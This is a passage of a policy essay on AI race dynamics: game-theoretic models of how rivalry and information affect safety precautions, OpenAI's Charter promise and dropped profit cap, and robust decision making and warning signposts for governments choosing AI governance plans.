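Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill *c* minus its level of precaution *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Skill mostly decides the race when *µ*, the maximum possible skill, is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when *µ* is small.

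Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium at each of three levels of information. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team's expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team wins, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.

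**When each team knows only its own capability**, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they seldom win, and the extra danger matters only if they do.

When every team knows everything, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level of *s* = gap/*e*, where *e* is enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety.

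Averaging over all possible capabilities, with *µ* at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance helps because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would benefit it. The risk can be higher when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's. With two teams and both *µ* and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability, 67% if they know both teams' capabilities, and 50% if they know neither.

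Lower enmity makes the race safer whenever there is any danger, which supports agreements to share the winnings. The table also shows the effect of unexpected newcomers, since going from two hostile teams to five does more harm than any change in what the teams know.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. That is much less true in 2026, when public indexes rank new models soon after release.

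### When disclosure helps

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. Their model has two states, and a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 95% chance if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

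Letting rivals see each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but both cut corners if they learn that they are close. In very decisive races the second effect is stronger, so openness is more dangerous than each side knowing only its own capability, while in less decisive races openness is safer. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes when decisiveness, *m*, is about 6. A state that doesn't even know its own capability is always at least as safe as one that does.

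They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. Openness might have prevented the American rush to build missiles. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were in a close race, and they sped up their own satellite programme.

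The missile example is weaker than it looks, because the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead and had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. The Manhattan Project also continued after Germany was no longer a rival. A race can create budgets and careers that outlast the rival, and the model leaves these out.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own precautions benefit it less, which is a concern for weakest-link risks. Under their formula for the case of no information, the level of safety each state chooses can fall by half if enmity is at its maximum and both states' precautions count equally.

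People seem to take risks when they fear losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Their choices depended on their opponent's behaviour, their own early choices, their fear of falling behind and their attitude to risk. However, a player's unsafe choices endangered only that player. Volunteers might take more or fewer risks if a disaster also hurt everyone else.

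Whether AI companies should disclose more therefore depends partly on how much a small lead matters. The lead has changed often since 2023, which suggests that small leads have not mattered much so far. But if AI begins to do most AI research, a lead of a few weeks might become permanent, and publishing each company's progress could then make the race more dangerous.

The case for disclosure is stronger once companies have agreed to go slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slow pace, presumably because neither can see whether the other is cheating. So not knowing who is ahead can help companies reach an agreement, but they may need to see each other's progress to keep it.

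### OpenAI's two early promises

OpenAI made two promises of this kind before anyone could tell whether it would succeed. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This promise differs from the competitor clauses that companies later wrote into their safety frameworks, which let them relax their own safety commitments when a rival is careless.

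The second promise came when OpenAI (2019) created a for-profit arm and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. This is close to a Windfall Clause with a 100% rate, except that the threshold depended on the investment rather than the size of the world economy. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and in 2021 Altman said the multiple was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

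OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025. Altman announced in a May letter that everyone would hold ordinary shares instead (OpenAI, 2025), and the company completed the change that October. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) put the nonprofit's new stake at about $130 billion, roughly 26% of the company. The nonprofit also received a right to more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone.

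Replacing the old caps with a 26% stake leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does fairly well, and far worse off in the extreme case for which OpenAI had designed the caps. Suppose the caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total, an invented figure. If the company were eventually worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps and would now get $312 billion. If the company were worth $20 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $19 trillion and would now get $5.2 trillion, before counting any extra shares.

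The Charter promise formally remains in force. Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general, whose consent OpenAI wanted for the restructuring, obtained a commitment that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, found the promise still on OpenAI's website in September 2026 but noted that the company had given little indication of how it viewed the promise.

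*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves out the promise to step aside that OpenAI made in its Charter. Altman writes, more vaguely, that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, so Desmarais (2026) goes too far in reporting, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, that the company would no longer step aside. Still, the omission is a reason to doubt that OpenAI is preparing to keep the promise.

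The promise may also have less legal force than before. The old for-profit arm's operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain quotes, put the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. Directors of the new company must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, but OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as such a decision, and giving up the race to a rival might not count.

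It is also unclear when the promise would apply. If "success" means building AGI first, Metaculus forecasters in 2026 gave no rival more than about a 33% chance, so the typical trigger would not be met even if AGI were certain to arrive within two years. If it only means building AGI within two years, several rivals could qualify at once, and the Charter doesn't say which to help. OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor was safety-conscious, even though admitting this would end its business plan.

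### Did the promises weaken as OpenAI moved ahead?

The timing fits the theory. In 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees, and a cap on investors' returns at 100 times their investment seemed unlikely to matter. By May 2025 OpenAI had led Epoch AI's index for most of the previous two years, and the cap could plausibly have cost investors a great deal.

Altman gave nearly the opposite reason. In OpenAI's letter, he wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did with many good AGI companies. On this account, OpenAI dropped the promise because the winner had become harder to guess. A company with strong competitors is less likely to earn a windfall, so the argument has some merit. But a cap that investors never reach costs them nothing, so a lower chance of a windfall is a poor reason to remove it.

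OpenAI's need for money is a more convincing explanation. According to the same letter, it needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman also said the change would make it easier to raise capital and buy other companies. Investors who could buy uncapped shares in a rival had less reason to accept a cap at OpenAI. Firms that never sign an agreement create this problem for those that do, and it would have arisen even if nobody had known who was ahead.

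One company's history can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show a weakness in relying on the veil alone. In Buchanan's example, a court applies the liability rule after the accident, even though the driver who caused it would by then gladly change the rule. OpenAI and its investors, by contrast, could largely rewrite the cap themselves once it threatened to cost them money. The main outside check came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who insisted on keeping the Charter and the nonprofit's control but allowed the cap to be removed.

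On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. No company is yet a clear favourite to build AGI first, so the leading developers may still be unsure enough of winning to accept a rule that would bind the winner. They would have to agree on an enforcer at the same time, because the winner will have little reason to accept one later.

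## Comparing plans when the list of actors may be wrong

A government has to choose between plans that suit different key actors before it knows which actors it will face, because its officials don't have time to pursue every plan. If they spend years setting up an enforcer for a shared promise, they can't spend that time drafting a law or arranging repairs to hospital software.

The standard method is to list the possible futures, give each a probability, and pick the plan with the highest expected value, which is the average of its results weighted by those probabilities. This works well for an insurer with long records of house fires. There are no records of earlier races to build transformative AI, so the probabilities are guesses, and many planners just prepare for the future that seems most likely.

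### Testing plans against many futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes an alternative developed at RAND called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely each outcome is, or how good each outcome would be.

The planner starts with a candidate plan and uses a computer to test it against hundreds to millions of imagined futures. The planner then finds the futures in which the plan does badly, works out what they have in common, changes the plan to cope with them, and tests it again. The goal is a plan that does reasonably well in almost every future, even if some other plan would do better in any particular one. By the end, the planner also knows which futures the plan still handles badly, and so what the government is betting will not happen.

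Lempert and colleagues tried this on environmental policy for the twenty-first century. No fixed policy worked well in all the futures they tested. The most promising plan set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy every year to reach them, within limits on cost. The team then asked other colleagues to invent surprises and tested the plan against those too.

In this method, leaving out a future that matters is a worse mistake than including a silly one, because the planner can delete the silly one later. Lempert and colleagues recall that in 1893 an American press association asked 74 commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One predicted that businesses would communicate electrically and another predicted a three-hour working day, but nobody in 1893 could have known which predictions would come true.

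### A worked comparison

Suppose a government can focus on one of three plans: agreements with today's leading labs, laws that apply to any developer above a threshold, or resilience measures such as repairing software and screening DNA orders. The table scores each plan from 0 (useless) to 10 (excellent) in four futures. The scores are illustrative, and someone else who knew the same history could reasonably choose different ones. The numbers in brackets are regrets, meaning how far each plan scores below the best one for that future.

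| Plan | Today's leaders stay | A new domestic entrant leads | A Chinese lab leads | Open weights spread near-frontier ability | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with today's labs | 8 (0) | 3 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (3) | 3 |
| Threshold laws | 6 (2) | 6 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 (2) | 2 |
| Resilience | 4 (4) | 4 (2) | 4 (0) | 5 (0) | 4 |

The statistician L. J. Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. That rule selects threshold laws, although they are the best plan in only one of the four futures.

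Expected value can give a different answer. Let *p* be the chance that today's leaders stay, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. Across those three, agreements average 2 points and threshold laws 3.67, so agreements have the higher expected value when

8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 6*p* + 3.67(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above about 45%. Between 25% and 45%, threshold laws do best, and below 25% resilience does.

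A very cautious planner might look only at each plan's lowest score and choose resilience, which never scores below 4. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-policy models, describes this rule as often too conservative. In this example, choosing resilience would give up half the available benefit if today's leaders stayed in the lead.

Each of the three plans can therefore be the best choice under some reasonable rule, but people don't have to settle on one rule to make progress. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. If one official thinks the leaders have a 50% chance of staying and another thinks 90%, both should choose agreements on expected value. If their estimates are 40% and 50%, they should choose different plans, even though they disagree much less about the future.

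### How far the scores matter

If a single score in the table is raised or lowered by one point, threshold laws still have the lowest maximum regret in 20 of the 24 possible cases and tie with agreements in the other four. A two-point change can put agreements ahead. This happens if threshold laws score 1 when open weights spread, because small developers stay below the threshold, which raises the laws' maximum regret to 4.

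The expected-value result is more sensitive. If agreements score 7 instead of 8 when today's leaders stay, they beat threshold laws only if the leaders have more than about a 62% chance of staying. If agreements score 10, a 29% chance is enough.

A plan's regret also depends on which other plans it is compared with. Adding a reckless plan that scores 10 if today's leaders stay and 0 otherwise raises the largest regret of threshold laws to 4 but leaves that of agreements at 3. Agreements then become the better choice on this test, even though nobody using it would choose the reckless plan. Savage himself noted other flaws, including that people can manipulate the result by lying about how likely they think each future is. For this reason, Lempert and colleagues use regret mainly to find a plan's weak points, not to choose a plan automatically.

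*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises two philosophical challenges to robust planning. One is that it may seem sensible only because people are implicitly relying on the probabilities it was meant to avoid. For example, suppose we add a fifth future to the table, in which a secret national project takes over AI development, and score agreements and threshold laws at 1 and resilience at 4. Agreements and threshold laws then tie, each with a largest regret of 3. But we have to decide whether that future is plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgement of probability.

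They also ask why a planner should settle for a plan that is good enough rather than look for the best one. If every score has to be at least 3, only resilience qualifies, but if 2 is acceptable, threshold laws qualify too. The method gives no reason to choose one minimum over the other. I would treat robust decision making as a good way to find out where a plan fails, and leave the final choice to people who have to defend it.

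Robustness also suits some people better than others. Lempert and colleagues give the example of an entrepreneur who cares mostly about the few futures in which a great fortune is possible. Similarly, someone who thinks every ordinary plan leads to an AI catastrophe has little use for a plan that does moderately well across many futures, and may prefer one with a small chance of preventing the catastrophe.

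### Splitting the budget

A government can divide its budget among the plans. If a plan's benefit is proportional to the effort put into it, spending 40% on agreements, 30% on threshold laws and 30% on resilience gives scores of 6.2, 4.2, 2.2 and 3.2 in the four futures. The regret is 1.8 in every future, slightly below the largest regret for threshold laws alone, and no other split has a smaller maximum regret. By contrast, a government that maximised expected value would usually put its whole budget into one plan.

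Real measures aren't proportional in this way. Half a law may be worth nothing, whereas the first hospital repairs probably do more good than the last, because engineers can start with the most dangerous flaws. The three plans also draw on different resources. A threshold law takes a lot of legislators' time but fairly little money, while resilience needs a lot of money, so a government can often do more of both than it could if they drew on a single budget.

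### Keeping options open

So far the government has chosen once and kept to its choice. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that some government oversight will be unavoidable, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. If so, a government that waits for certainty will start too late, and one that writes detailed rules now will probably aim them at the wrong things.

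Their proposals include reporting duties, independent audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security for model weights, and a reserve of private-sector experts officials could call on in an emergency. The burden on companies would be small. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

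They want agencies to be able to update which models a law covers, as in their work on misspecified rules. If SB 1047 had become law, DeepSeek's release of R1 would have made the bill's $100 million cost threshold out of date within months.

Several of these measures would still work well if the key actors turned out to be unexpected. Experts who can test OpenAI's models can also test a newcomer's, and a whistleblower law can help officials learn about a lab they have never heard of, if someone inside is worried enough to report it.

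Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to such preparation. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, they argue, a 5% chance of making the transition to transformative AI go better would easily justify it. That argument is too broad, since it would support nearly any measure with a small chance of helping. Skilled staff and legislators' attention are also limited, so governments have to decide what to do first.

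A more serious objection is that officials could abuse a greater ability to intervene. Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers off their list for this reason. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which looked to them like an abuse of such powers. But they acknowledge that in a real emergency one might want the government to be able to cut a company out of military supply chains or force it to change a model.

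### Signposts for a change of key actor

Options are useful only to a government that eventually uses them, and Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers can pretend to be flexible to postpone hard choices. Signposts make such postponement harder. In the planning method of James Dewar, also of RAND, a signpost is an observation that indicates planners should change their mix of actions. Some of those actions influence which future arrives, and others, called hedges, limit the damage from a bad one.

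Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends agreeing on triggers in advance, so that stricter controls start automatically when a dangerous capability or a pattern of incidents appears. A change of key actor could have triggers too. The ones below are suggestions:

| What to watch | Possible trigger | Newcomer it might have revealed | First response |
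|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ownership | A company outside existing agreements controls a tenth as many AI chips as the largest developer | DeepSeek, whose parent fund reportedly bought about 10,000 processors | Ask what it is training and how it secures its models |
| Capability lag | A developer outside existing agreements comes within six months of the best public model | Moonshot | Test its models and warn the defenders of critical systems |
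| Staff movement | Five senior researchers leave leading labs for the same new company within a year | Anthropic | Offer it the same terms as existing signatories before it trains a frontier model |

It is easy to choose triggers that fit newcomers we already know about, and even these triggers would each have missed some of those newcomers. Watching departures from American labs would probably not have revealed DeepSeek, and measuring capability lag gives no information about models that a company keeps internal.

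Signposts can also raise false alarms. Safe Superintelligence would probably have triggered the staff signpost in 2024, but it still has no model on Epoch AI's index. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed.

Suppose two of twenty young labs will become key actors, and a signpost flags 80% of future key actors but also 20% of the rest. On average it flags 1.6 labs correctly and 3.6 wrongly, so fewer than a third of the flags are right. If the government waits until two independent signposts of the same quality flag the same lab, it will be right nearly two thirds of the time, but its chance of catching a future key actor falls from 80% to 64%. The government should therefore respond to a single signpost with a cheap measure, such as a visit or a request for documents,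 and can save expensive measures for labs that several signposts flag.

The value of monitoring also depends on how early the warning comes. Suppose a government starts with agreements and shifts its effort as soon as a signpost shows that the leaders are changing. If it shifts in time, it might score 7, 5, 3 and 4 in the four futures, for a regret of 1 in each. If the warning comes too late, it scores 7, 3, 1 and 2. It has then paid for monitoring and done no better than with agreements alone. Late warnings are a realistic worry, since American intelligence agencies tended to revise their lists of future nuclear powers only after a surprise.

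Somebody also has to act on the warning. Mengesha suggests that organisations could post a bond and forfeit it if they fail to act when their own declared trigger is met. Governments are harder to penalise this way, but a legislature could set a deadline for officials to act or publish their reasons for not acting.

### Betting on a winner

Keeping options open is hardest in a race between states, because each may feel it has to commit to winning. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that no state can justifiably be confident of winning an AI arms race. Even experts disagree about what current systems can do, new methods keep reducing the need for computing power, and states know little about what their rivals have discovered or stolen. A clear technical lead may also not become a military one, because new weapons often perform unpredictably in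 war.

Drexler adds that becoming confident could be more dangerous than staying uncertain. A state that believed it was about to lose permanently might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. He therefore recommends that rivals begin with small steps that help both sides, such as improving defences and finding ways to verify each other's weapons. They could start while still competing and move toward cooperation as the dangers became clearer.

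I find the argument against betting everything on victory convincing, but uncertainty may not make states more cautious. A government can be overconfident, or it can race because it fears its rival is ahead, as the United States did over long-range missiles.

Simulation games offer some evidence about how people behave in such a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams played the US government, the Chinese government and two large technology companies. Every turn, each team chose policies and divided its research effort without knowing what the others had chosen.

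The companies usually sided with their own governments. Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI in the same final turn, so there was no single winner. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader, much as Drexler fears. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Facilitators almost always offered teams the chance to delay releasing their most advanced system over safety concerns, but no team took it.

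Players often resisted a scenario in which one company became rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think their resistance might be realistic, but it might also be a failure of imagination, since the East India Company once had extraordinary power. People who can't imagine a company having that much power are unlikely to plan for it.

The games also treated start-ups only as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups were producing the best AI products in reality. Negotiating with Google and Microsoft doesn't give players practice at deciding what to do about a newcomer like DeepSeek. Facilitators could easily fix this by adding a new team halfway through without warning.

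The findings depend heavily on three people who helped design the game, ran it and then wrote about it. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The games are therefore better evidence of what players and designers assume about a race than of how a real race would go.

### The case for concentrating on today's leaders

The designers included so few teams because, in early versions, teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it had few useful moves and rarely affected the outcome. If the real world is similar, planning for unknown actors may distract from the few organisations that already have most of the power.

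Forecasts support this view. Metaculus gave an 81% chance that Alphabet, Anthropic or OpenAI would develop AGI first. If we use that as the chance that today's leaders stay in the lead, agreements have an expected value of 6.9, well above threshold laws at 5.6 and resilience at 4.1.

The case is strongest if AI arrives soon, because turnover has less time to change the leaders. With a 15% yearly chance that the list fails and the same illustrative scores, the expected values are:

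| Years until transformative AI | Chance that today's leaders stay | Agreements | Threshold laws | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 44% | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 20% | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Agreements are the better plan if AI arrives within a little under five years. If the list of actors fails at a rate of only 5% a year, they are better if AI arrives within about fifteen years.

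Governments can also influence today's leading AI companies immediately, because they buy the companies' products, know their executives and can call them to a meeting. Nobody can negotiate with a company that doesn't exist yet. If the next two years are decisive, a modest safety improvement at OpenAI could matter more than an excellent law that takes effect in the third year.

The rising cost of training also deters newcomers, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that even OpenAI and Anthropic partnered with much larger firms. They add that talented researchers like to work with each other, which helps a leading lab stay ahead.

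Finally, the practices of today's leaders can become rules for later ones. California now requires large developers to have safety frameworks, a practice that began at Anthropic, so a company founded next year could have to adopt one too. Working with the current leaders may therefore be one of the better ways to influence their successors.

These are good arguments, but they depend on agreements achieving more with today's leaders than a law would. If agreements score 6 instead of 8 when the leaders stay, threshold laws do at least as well in every future in the table, so agreements can't be the better choice however likely each future is. Voluntary promises have often been vague, and companies have weakened some of the strictest. To score 8, agreements would have to be much firmer, for example by giving auditors real access and penalizing companies that shut them out.

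High costs also protect the leaders' position better than they protect everyone else, because they make it hard to overtake the leaders but not to get close enough to do serious harm. Bad practices may spread too, as the competitor clauses in safety frameworks show.

The argument from short timelines is harder to answer. Someone confident that transformative AI will arrive within two years should probably spend most of their effort on the current leaders. But few people can justify that confidence. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in ten, the expected values of agreements and threshold laws are almost identical, at about 4.8 and 4.7.

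When the choice is that close, it matters more which work with today's leaders would still be useful after others replace them. A private understanding with Sam Altman may be worthless if another company takes the lead. Inspectors who learned their job at OpenAI can inspect that company too, if the law gives them access.
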